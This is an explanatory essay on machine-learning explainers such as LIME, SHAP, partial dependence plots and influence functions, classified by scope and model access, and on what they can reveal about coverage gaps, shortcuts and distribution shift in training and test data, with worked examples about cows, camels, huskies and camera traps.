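# Local, Global, Model-Specific and Model-Agnostic Explainers, and What They Reveal About Gaps in Training and Test Data

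## What is a gap in the data, and how could an explanation reveal one?

An explainer is a method that takes a machine-learning model, and usually some data, and returns an account of why the model predicts as it does. Some explainers explain a single prediction, and others explain a model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. Some work on any model, while others need the internals of one kind. Developers use explainers to justify decisions, satisfy regulators and debug models, which includes finding out what is missing or misleading in the data behind a model. Because an explanation describes the model, someone still has to examine data to determine whether there is a gap.

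### Training, test and deployment data

In supervised learning, a developer starts with labelled examples. Each example has features x, the measurements or pixels that the model receives, and a label y, the correct answer. A training algorithm adjusts a function f until its outputs f(x) closely match the labels in one set of examples, the training data. The result is the fitted model. The developer then scores the model on labelled examples held back from training, the test data. Once in use, the model receives deployment data, which usually have no labels, so nobody can score the model on them directly.

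The test score therefore has to stand in for a score that nobody has. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what such scores can support, distinguish empirical error from expected error. The empirical error is the average over the n test examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. The expected error is the same average over the whole population from which the test examples came. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model (no one trained on them), the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. If the deployment data come from that same distribution, the expected error is also the error to expect in use. But all three conditions can hold when the deployment data come from a different distribution, and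 then even an excellent estimate is for the wrong population.

Developers commonly make a test set by pooling all their data, shuffling it and splitting it at random, which does nothing to expose the difference. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had a similar mix. This shuffling discarded the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

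The drop can be large when the test data come from elsewhere. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on animal photographs from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. It misclassified 19.06% of new photographs from the same ten places and 41.04% of photographs from nine other places in the same region, with a similar mix of species. Much larger pretrained models have not removed the problem. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on paired images and text, was trained on African camera-trap data and then reached 84.77% accuracy on African data but only 16.17% on American data. This comparison is less clean than the first because the species change along with the scenery.

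### Kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a kind of input that occurs in use but is absent or rare in a dataset. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training data contained none. If a kind of input is rare in the training data, a developer can give its examples more weight, in proportion to how much more common they are in use. This does not work for a kind with zero probability in the training data, because the weight would have to be infinite. The developer has to add new examples instead.

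A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Shortcuts and coverage gaps often occur together because the examples that would contradict the shortcut were often never collected.

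A wrong label is an error in y, and x may be correct. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, suggests looking at the explanation for the prediction with the worst error. The error may be large because the example is hard, the model is too weak, or the label is wrong, and someone still has to recheck the label to know which.

A shared gap is present in both the training and the test data, so the test score does not reveal it. The textbook chapter on shift describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simplistic texture, and the detector had learned that texture. A test set ten times larger from the same engine would not have exposed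 the problem.

Two further terms describe changes between collection and use. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between inputs and correct labels, P(y | x), does not, so the old labels remain correct. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the old labels may no longer be correct. For example, the usual name for the same soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another. In the textbook's extreme example, every cat is relabelled a dog and every dog a cat, while the photographs stay the same. An explainer given only the model and the unlabelled photographs would return the same output before and after the relabelling.

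### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Later papers sometimes credit it to Beery and colleagues. Their paper has a figure of cows on beaches that a commercial image-recognition service missed or labelled badly, but no experiment with camels. The numbers that follow are also invented.

Suppose the training data are 100 photographs of cows on grass and 100 of camels on sand. The test set has 40 more photographs from the same source, 20 of each animal, again with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A model that uses only the background, answering "cow" for green and "camel" for beige, scores 100% on both the training and test data. A model that recognises the animals perfectly by shape also scores 100% on both, so the two models can't be told apart by their scores.

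Now suppose that, in use, 20% of photographs show one animal on the other's usual background. The shape model still scores 100%. The background model scores 80% because it gets every swapped photograph wrong.

The test set contains no swapped photographs because of where its photographs came from, not because there are only 40 of them. If the 40 had been drawn at random from the deployment data, the chance of drawing no swapped ones would have been 0.8 to the power 40, or about 1 in 7,500. A test set of 4,000 photographs from the original source would also have contained none.

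This case combines several faults. The training set lacks cows on sand and camels on grass, which is a coverage gap, and the test set shares it. The background is a shortcut. The change in backgrounds when the model is in use is a covariate shift, since a cow on sand is still a cow. But a model that uses only the background discards the information that keeps the relation between photograph and label stable. If the two animals are equally common in use, cows fall from 100% to 80% of the photographs with grass, which amounts to a concept shift for that model.

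### From an explanation to a claim about the data

An explainer applied to the background model could add information missing from the scores by marking the grass, rather than the cow, as the part of the picture that produced the answer "cow". Drawing a conclusion about the photographs from that result takes three steps.

First, the explainer shows what the model relies on. At this point the finding, "the answer depends on the background", is only about the model.

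Next, a person forms a hypothesis about the data, and a natural one is "We have no cows away from grass." The person, not the explainer, has to know that cows also stand on beaches and ask where the photographs came from. Other hypotheses fit the same explanation. The training data may contain plenty of cows on sand that the training algorithm made little use of. Or backgrounds may predict cows just as reliably where the model is used, in which case relying on them is undesirable but harmless for now.

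The last step is to count or collect data. Someone tags the background of each training photograph and finds that 0 of 100 cows are on sand. This is a coverage gap only if such photographs occur in use, so they also tag a sample of deployment photographs, say 200, and find that about 40 are swapped. To learn whether the gap harms the model's performance, the developer labels those 40 and scores the model on them. If adding other swapped photographs to the training data and refitting the model reduces the errors on these 40, the gap was very probably a cause. The second step remains a guess until someone carries out these checks, because each could have come out differently.

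In the camera-trap study, unfamiliar scenery probably accounts for a good part, but not all, of the extra errors at new locations. Cropping each photograph to a box around the animal removes most of the scenery. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on such crops, error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, and the difference between the two shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 11. Lighting, camera angle or the strip of ground left inside the box may account for the remaining difference, but the results on crops don't show which.

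### Other reasons for relying on a bad feature

The first step never establishes a gap on its own, because what a model relies on depends on more than the data. Geirhos and colleagues list four factors: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure.

Their toy example shows the effect of architecture alone. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learns to classify by position and does no better than chance when the positions change. A convolutional network could not learn this shortcut because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. Although the same positions would be missing from both networks' training images, only an explanation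 of the first network would point towards the gap, so an unremarkable explanation is not evidence of complete data either.

Something similar happens with real records. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, trained two kinds of neural network on the same 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate. An explainer called DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing a network's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input, gave age and gender an importance near zero in one network and clearly more in the other. Anyone who treated the importance of age as a fact about the admissions would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two networks. Molnar's chapter calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible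 accounts of one killing. It adds that studying a model in place of the data requires assuming that the model's structure reflects the world.

Training can make a model rely on the background even when the data has no gap. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reduces the cow and camel problem to two numbers per example, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. The shape always equals the label, +1 or −1. The background matches the label with probability p, so all four combinations of animal and background occur. For any p below 1, the linear classifier with the widest margin between the two classes gives the background no weight. Gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of fitting, approaches that classifier very slowly. Its first steps increase the background's weight in proportion to 2p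 − 1, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9, compared with 1 for the shape. The background's weight relative to the shape's then shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of training time. A developer who stops training at any practical point therefore gets a model that uses the background, even though the shape alone was enough to classify every example.

The same paper identifies a second mechanism, which depends on how hard the examples are to separate. Fitting many animals by shape takes larger weights than fitting a few, and training favours small weights. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the background for the majority and shape for the few exceptions. In the linear tasks the paper analyses, both effects disappear as the groups become balanced.

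It is less clear how strong such preferences are in larger networks. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built synthetic data in which the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each of the more complex ones 100%. The networks relied on the simplest feature alone, although the training data contained the evidence for the better ones. However, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks still learned the complex feature well when the simple feature matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images rather than all of them. In later theoretical work, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that reliance on the simple feature depends partly on the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations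 with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that networks learn a misleading feature faster than the proper one early in training if the misleading feature is frequent and strong enough.

For the invented photographs, the next step depends on how many show cows on sand. If there are none, someone has to photograph some. If there are 10 among the 100, the developer can first try giving those 10 more weight, which requires no new photographs. That may not be enough, because the training data would still include only 10 cows on sand.

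## What separates local from global explainers, and model-specific from model-agnostic ones?

Researchers usually sort explainers by what they explain (scope) and what they need from the model (access). A local explainer explains a single prediction, while a global explainer explains the model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. A model-agnostic explainer needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific explainer needs the internals or structure of one class of model, such as the splits of a decision tree or the gradients of a neural network, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input or a weight changes.

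### Scope and access in simple cases

A linear model shows the difference between global and local explanations. It computes f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with fixed coefficients βᵢ. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) treats βᵢ as a global explanation of feature i and βᵢxᵢ, the amount the feature adds to one prediction, as a local one. Suppose a loan model subtracts 50 points for each missed payment and adds 2 for each year at the same address. Missed payments have the larger coefficient in absolute value, but for an applicant with no missed payments and ten years at one address, they contribute 0 points and the address contributes 20. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the local explainer LIME, notes that in complex models too, a feature can be important globally but not for a particular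 prediction, or the reverse.

The product βᵢxᵢ compares a feature's value with zero, and the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction about a man. His gender contributes 0 if male is coded as 0 but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model are equivalent and make the same prediction. Comparing the value with the feature's average instead, using βᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), removes this discrepancy but makes the local explanation depend on the data used to compute the average.

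Model-agnostic explainers all follow roughly the same procedure, which *Methods Overview* breaks into four steps: sample some data, change it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. Permutation feature importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error rises. This works the same way for a neural network, a decision tree or a vendor's closed product. Model-specific explainers work only for certain kinds of model, but in return they are usually faster or show the model's inner workings.

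The two distinctions together give four categories. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) classify 14 methods and one group of models this way in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. The last column of the table below lists their entries.

| Cell | Example | Entries in their classification |
|---|---|---|
| Local, model-agnostic | LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of one input | LIME, anchors, counterfactual examples, adversarial examples, influential instances, prototypical examples, KernelSHAP, individual conditional expectation (ICE) |
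| Local, model-specific | TreeSHAP uses the splits of decision trees to divide one prediction among the features | TreeSHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Global, model-agnostic | A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction at each value of one feature | Model extraction, partial dependence plot |
| Global, model-specific | Gini importance adds up how well the splits on each feature separate the classes in a random forest | Interpretable models, such as linear regression and decision trees |

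Anchors are rules that keep a prediction fixed whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual example is an input altered in a way that changes the model's prediction, and an adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model fail. Model extraction fits a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one across all inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT trace a neural network's output back to its inputs.

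Twelve of the table's 15 entries are local, and the global, model-specific cell contains no method that people apply to an opaque model. Gini importance belongs in that cell, and so do methods that show what a unit inside a network responds to, which Jia and colleagues describe in their text but leave out of the table. They also write that prototypical examples can help people understand either one prediction or the whole model, but the table lists them only as local.

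### Transparent models

Some models, such as short decision trees and linear regressions with few features, are transparent, meaning that people can understand them from their structure. An older distinction separates this intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc methods, which people apply to a model after training. The local/global and model-specific/model-agnostic distinctions overlap with this older one but do not replace it.

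A transparent model belongs in the table only when someone reads its coefficients or branches, because the model is not itself an explainer. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, so *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, classes every interpretation of such a model's own structure as model-specific. Whether the interpretation is local or global is less settled. Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that a very large decision tree may be incomprehensible as a whole, although a person can still follow the path behind one classification. Such a tree provides a local explanation but no usable global one. Post-hoc methods such as permutation importance also work on transparent models, including decision trees.

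### Cases that are hard to classify

Confusion about scope most often comes from averaging. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one example changes as one feature varies, and a partial dependence plot averages these curves over a dataset. Jia and colleagues therefore class ICE as local and partial dependence as global. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) groups both under global tools but notes that ICE gives a separate curve for each example.

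The same thing happens when someone runs LIME on many inputs and averages the results. Each run is still local, but the average describes a set of predictions and is global. The average may also hide what the separate explanations showed. If a feature adds 0.3 to the score in half of the cases and subtracts 0.3 in the other half, its average contribution is 0, but the average is 0.3 if the signs are ignored. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid averaging in their extension, SP-LIME, which picks a small, varied set of explained predictions to represent the model. Both kinds of summary cover only the inputs that someone chose to explain. If none of the test photographs shows a cow on sand, neither summary will include an explanation for one.

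SHAP, a family of explainers based on a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists SHAP as both local and global, again because people combine its local results. KernelSHAP, which is model-agnostic, estimates each feature's share from the model's outputs for many altered inputs. TreeSHAP, which is specific to tree models, calculates the shares exactly from the structure of the trees. The two have the same scope, but the difference in access has a large effect on computing time. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used data on 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features. They estimated that model-agnostic methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for basic explanations and more than three years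 for explanations that include interactions between pairs of features.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that, for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is given by the earlier formula, the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Someone with the coefficients can calculate this value directly, and someone without them can estimate it by querying the model. "Model-specific" and "model-agnostic" therefore describe how a method obtains its answer. Two SHAP results can still differ if they use different rules for filling in the features that the explainer removes. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of rule as separate from the method of estimation.

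Concept vectors are directions in a network's internal activations that represent concepts people recognise, such as grass. They are model-specific because finding them requires access to those activations. They can give both local and global explanations. The effect of the grass direction on the cow score for one photograph is a local explanation, while the share of all cow photographs in which it raises that score is a global one.

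Influence functions estimate how much a training example affected a prediction. Jia and colleagues list influential instances as model-agnostic, but the usual method, from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), needs gradients and calculations with second derivatives. *Methods Overview* therefore puts influential instances among the techniques for neural networks. The model-agnostic label suits the quantity this method approximates, which is how much the prediction would change if the model were retrained without the example. Retraining works for any class of model, but it requires the training data and the training algorithm, whereas model-agnostic methods usually need only a model's inputs and outputs.

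### Søgaard's objections

Some researchers attribute these difficulties to the categories themselves. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and judged every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently. Most called LIME local, for instance, but one called it both local and global.

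He considers the intrinsic/post-hoc distinction the most problematic. "Post-hoc" means after a prediction for a local method, but after training for a global one. Some methods also don't fit clearly into either category. One example is a probe, a small classifier that detects some property in a network's internal activity, when a developer trains it alongside the network during the last round of training.

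He objects to the term "model-specific" because the models in use keep changing. A method that applies to every known architecture may not apply to a new one, which would turn it from model-agnostic into model-specific. This is a fair criticism of definitions based on how many models a method covers. It applies less to a definition based on access, because integrated gradients need gradients no matter how many models have them.

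Speith reviewed eleven papers with taxonomies and reached a milder conclusion. The taxonomies agreed more about stage (intrinsic or post-hoc), access and scope than about other categories, and many of their conflicts came from classifying methods by different properties. LIME appears as a surrogate model in one survey, as explanation by simplification in another and as feature importance in a third, and all three descriptions are accurate. Some authors also add middle categories, such as "cohort" between local and global, and "model-class-specific" between specific and agnostic, which would suit influence functions well.

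Søgaard bases the local/global distinction on how a method produces its output, rather than on the usual criterion of what the output describes. He defines a method as global if and only if it fits parameters to a sample by minimising some objective. A method that fits no parameters can run on a single input, but a global method typically needs a representative sample because its parameters reflect whatever the sample contains. For example, a concept vector for grass fitted only to photographs of green lawns may miss dry grass.

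Taken literally, this criterion classifies several familiar methods oddly. LIME would be global, because it fits coefficients to a sample of altered inputs and Søgaard lists linear approximation as a fitting procedure, yet he counts LIME as local. KernelSHAP would also be global, since *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that it amounts to fitting a linear model to altered inputs by squared error. TreeSHAP would be local because it calculates the shares without fitting anything. A partial dependence plot would also be local, although it averages over a dataset and changes whenever the dataset does.

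The criterion is more helpful with FastSHAP, which Chen and colleagues describe as a separate model that learns from many examples to produce SHAP values in a single step. The usual criterion makes FastSHAP local because each output explains one prediction. But if the examples used to train it include no cows on sand, its explanation for a cow on sand may be poor, and the label "local" doesn't indicate this. Anyone looking for gaps in data needs to know both what an output describes and which sample it depends on. Since neither reliably predicts the other, it is simpler to keep the usual criterion for what the output describes and record the sample separately.

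Newer taxonomies have mostly kept both distinctions and added to them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) separates local from global explainers, then divides the local ones by access to the model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review explainers for microscope images of tissue. They treat stage, access and scope as independent and add a regional or whole-slide level between local and global. They find that most methods in their field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also sorts methods by what they return and how they compute it.

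*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) also includes "data-related explainability", which concerns the dataset instead of the model. Søgaard had already rightly objected to an older survey's similar category because such analyses do not refer to a model at all.

### Exact definitions and their costs

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines "local" and "global" mathematically for classifiers with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. A set S of features is a local sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if holding those features at their values in x keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. S is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every possible x.

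A model with two features, shape (cow or camel) and background (grass or sand), might answer "cow" if it detects either a cow's shape or grass. For a cow on grass, either feature alone is a local sufficient reason. For a camel on sand, only the two together are sufficient. The smallest global sufficient reason therefore contains both features.

The paper connects the two levels through local contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that can change the prediction for some input when their values change. A global sufficient reason must be a hitting set of these reasons, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. Otherwise, the prediction could change while all the supposedly sufficient features stayed fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest hitting set is a smallest global sufficient reason. In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4}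 and {4,5,6}, and {2,4} shares a feature with all three.

The example illustrates hitting sets, but it could not be the complete list for a real classifier. The sets {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also hit all three, whereas the paper proves that the minimal global sufficient reason is unique. This is because if changing features 1 and 2 together changes a prediction, changing them one at a time must change it at one of the two steps, so the complete list would also contain {1} or {2}.

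Bassan and colleagues then compare how hard local and global questions are to answer, measured by how worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem. Their decision trees belong to a slightly broader class called free binary decision diagrams, and their neural networks are ordinary feed-forward ones. In the table, "same" means the local and global versions of a question belong to the same complexity class.

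| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Global harder | Same | Same |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Global harder | Global easier | Global easier |
| Is this feature redundant? | Same | Global easier | Global easier |
| Is this feature necessary? | Same | Same | Global harder |
| With this set fixed, what share of the other features' values keeps the prediction? | Same | Same | Same |

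Only the second question fully fits the often-quoted pattern, in which global explanation is harder than local explanation for linear models but easier for trees and networks. For one prediction of a linear classifier, a program can rank the features by how far each could move the weighted total, then keep the top ones until the rest cannot reverse the answer. The global version is harder because a feature with a tiny weight may still decide some prediction. The program has to check whether some combination of the other weights brings the total close enough to the threshold for that feature to matter, which is a form of the subset-sum problem.

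In trees and networks, the number of minimal sufficient sets for one prediction can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding the smallest means searching among them. The global minimal sufficient set is unique, so a program can find it by removing features one at a time, in any order.

The results for linear classifiers and trees assume that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The results in the two rows where the global question is easier for networks depend on a stronger assumption, also widely believed, that the problems one level above NP and its counterpart coNP are strictly harder than those in coNP. The easier global question can still be hard for networks. Finding the smallest global sufficient set is fast for trees but coNP-complete for networks, which means that no known method is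 fast in every case.

These results do not carry over to LIME, SHAP or partial dependence plots, which measure different things. "Global" also has a stricter meaning here, covering every combination of feature values, including ones that no dataset contains. If a model uses only the background, the background is its smallest global sufficient reason, whichever photographs the developer collected. The analysis would identify the shortcut even if the training and test sets had the same gap, but it could not show that any photographs were missing, because it uses no data.

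### What each type of explainer needs

Explainers in everyday use do depend on data, and their requirements limit which gaps they can help to find.

| Explainer | Cell | Access to the model | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local, agnostic | Outputs | One input and altered copies of it | No |
| KernelSHAP | Local, agnostic | Outputs | One input and background data | No |
| Integrated gradients | Local, specific | Gradients | One input and a reference input | No |
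| Influence functions | Local, specific | Gradients and second derivatives | One test example and the training data | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Global, agnostic | Outputs | A dataset | No |
| Permutation importance | Global, agnostic | Outputs | A dataset | Yes |
| Gini importance | Global, specific | The fitted trees | None after training | None after training |
| Concept vectors | Global, specific | Internal activity and gradients | Examples of the concept and inputs to test | For the concept and the class under study |

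Whether an explainer needs labels matters because deployment data usually have none. A developer can run LIME or a partial dependence plot on new, unlabeled photographs from the field, including kinds that the test set lacks, but the result will not show whether the model's predictions are correct. Permutation importance measures a rise in error, so it needs labels. In practice, developers often compute it on the test set, which may share gaps with the training data.

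A local explainer also needs someone to choose the input. If a test set has no photographs of cows on sand, nobody can choose one to explain, and in a large stream of deployment photographs, someone has to notice one first. Global explainers avoid this choice but tend to hide rare cases. If a model behaves differently on 1% of inputs, those inputs contribute only 1% of the average. *Methods Overview* suggests applying global methods to subsets of the data, which helps if someone already knows which subset to examine.

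Background data can hide a shortcut too. If every background photograph shows the same kind of grass, KernelSHAP replaces grass with grass, so the prediction does not change and the grass gets no credit. Chen and colleagues note that developers draw background examples from either the training or the test data, so a gap in that source can carry over into the explanation.

Who can carry out the search depends on their access to the model and its training data. A hospital that buys a closed diagnostic product can use only model-agnostic explainers. If it obtains the model's weights, it can also use gradient-based methods. Tracing a prediction to individual training examples with influence functions still requires the training data, which the vendor may not share.

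## What can a local, model-agnostic explanation show about missing data?

LIME, KernelSHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations work by altering one input and checking how the model's output changes. Many of the altered inputs resemble nothing in the training data, so the explanation depends partly on how the model behaves where it had no examples. This can help a developer find a gap in the training data, but it can also produce results that don't apply to real inputs.

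### How LIME explains a prediction

To explain a prediction with LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), Ribeiro and colleagues start by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so the original input is all ones. LIME then takes four steps:

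1. It makes altered copies of the input. For each copy, it picks at random how many parts to keep and which ones, then deletes the other words or greys out the other patches.
2. It runs the model on each copy z and records the output f(z), such as the probability of "cow".
3. It gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
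4. It selects a small number of parts, often around ten, and fits a linear model g to the recorded outputs, minimising the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. If the patch of grass has a large positive coefficient for "cow", greying out the grass tends to lower the cow score. This is evidence that the model relies on the grass, but it doesn't show how the model would score a photograph of a cow on a beach, because LIME only runs the model on copies of the original image with patches greyed out.

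The choice of parts also limits which gaps LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which patches cannot explain because the tone covers the whole image. LIME might have a similar problem with a camera-trap model trained without night photographs, since darkness also covers the whole image.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The 2016 LIME paper also describes a well-known experiment on a deliberately biased dataset. The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier classified the animal as a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and as a husky otherwise, regardless of the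 animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, which were all correct except for those on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

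| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment was easy in some respects. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow, helped by two revealing mistakes among only ten photographs. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The students also had to work out only what the model used, not whether the training data lacked wolves without snow, because the researchers had left those wolves out themselves. Later user studies are a harder test because participants do not know what fault to expect.

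### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of choice. Shapley values instead follow a rule from game theory, in which players share a payout according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join the game. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

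where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds at that point. Together, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and v(∅), the output when no feature is known.

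*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proves that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this one has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if a change to the model never reduces what a feature adds, the feature's attribution does not fall.

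But the proof doesn't specify how to define v(S). Most models can't run with features missing, so the explainer has to fill in values for them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of filling them in give very different attributions, and conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning.

KernelSHAP fills the missing features from background data. For each set S, it keeps the input's own values for the features in S, copies the rest from a background example, runs the model, and averages the outputs over the background examples. Because the number of sets doubles with every added feature, passing a million at 20 features, KernelSHAP usually tries only a sample of them. (TreeSHAP avoids this for tree models.) It then fits a linear model to the averages, as LIME does, but with the weight

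(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the output exactly in both cases. If the program includes every set, the coefficients equal the Shapley values for that background data, and otherwise they are estimates.

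### Three models that agree on all the data

The cows and camels can be reduced to two yes-or-no features. Let x₁ be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let x₂ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The label is 1 for a cow. The data contain only (0,0) with label 0 and (1,1) with label 1. Three models fit them perfectly:

| Input | Photograph | Label in the data | Model x₁ | Model x₂ | Model x₁·x₂ |
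|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | Cow on sand | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | Camel on grass | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A test set from the same source would give all three models 100%. Now suppose a developer explains the prediction for (1,1), using (0,0) as the only background example, a version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Two features can join in two orders, so

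φ₁ = ½[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(1,1) − f(0,1)].

Every model gives f(0,0) = 0 and f(1,1) = 1, which leaves

φ₁ = ½[1 + f(1,0) − f(0,1)] and φ₂ = ½[1 − f(1,0) + f(0,1)].

The attributions are (1,0) for the model x₁, (0,1) for x₂ and (½,½) for x₁·x₂. The differences come entirely from the models' outputs for a cow on sand and a camel on grass, which the data never contained.

The explainer shows how each model fills the gap, which the test score could not do. A developer who sees (0,1) has good reason to photograph some cows on sand, because the model will classify them as camels. However, the attributions are not a complete description of how a model fills the gap. A fourth model, x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, outputs "cow" if it detects either a cow's shape or grass. It gets the same attributions as x₁·x₂, (½,½), although it classifies both of the missing photographs as cows and x₁·x₂ classifies both as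 camels. The formula contains only the difference between the two unseen outputs, so running the model on the two inputs would be more informative.

The same calculation can reflect behaviour that no real input would trigger. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which the explainer keeps "never married" from one person and fills in "husband" from another. Two models that differ only in how they handle this combination might get different attributions, even though the difference would affect no real person. The algebra is the same as for the cow on sand, so identifying which unseen combination is a gap in the data requires knowing that cows visit beaches and that husbands are married.

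In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) object that many explainers query models where they had no data, and that models fitted to the same data, with similar test scores, give different predictions there. They accept such queries for debugging and robustness checks, but think most users want to know how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent. Looking for gaps in the data is a kind of debugging, so it falls under their exception.

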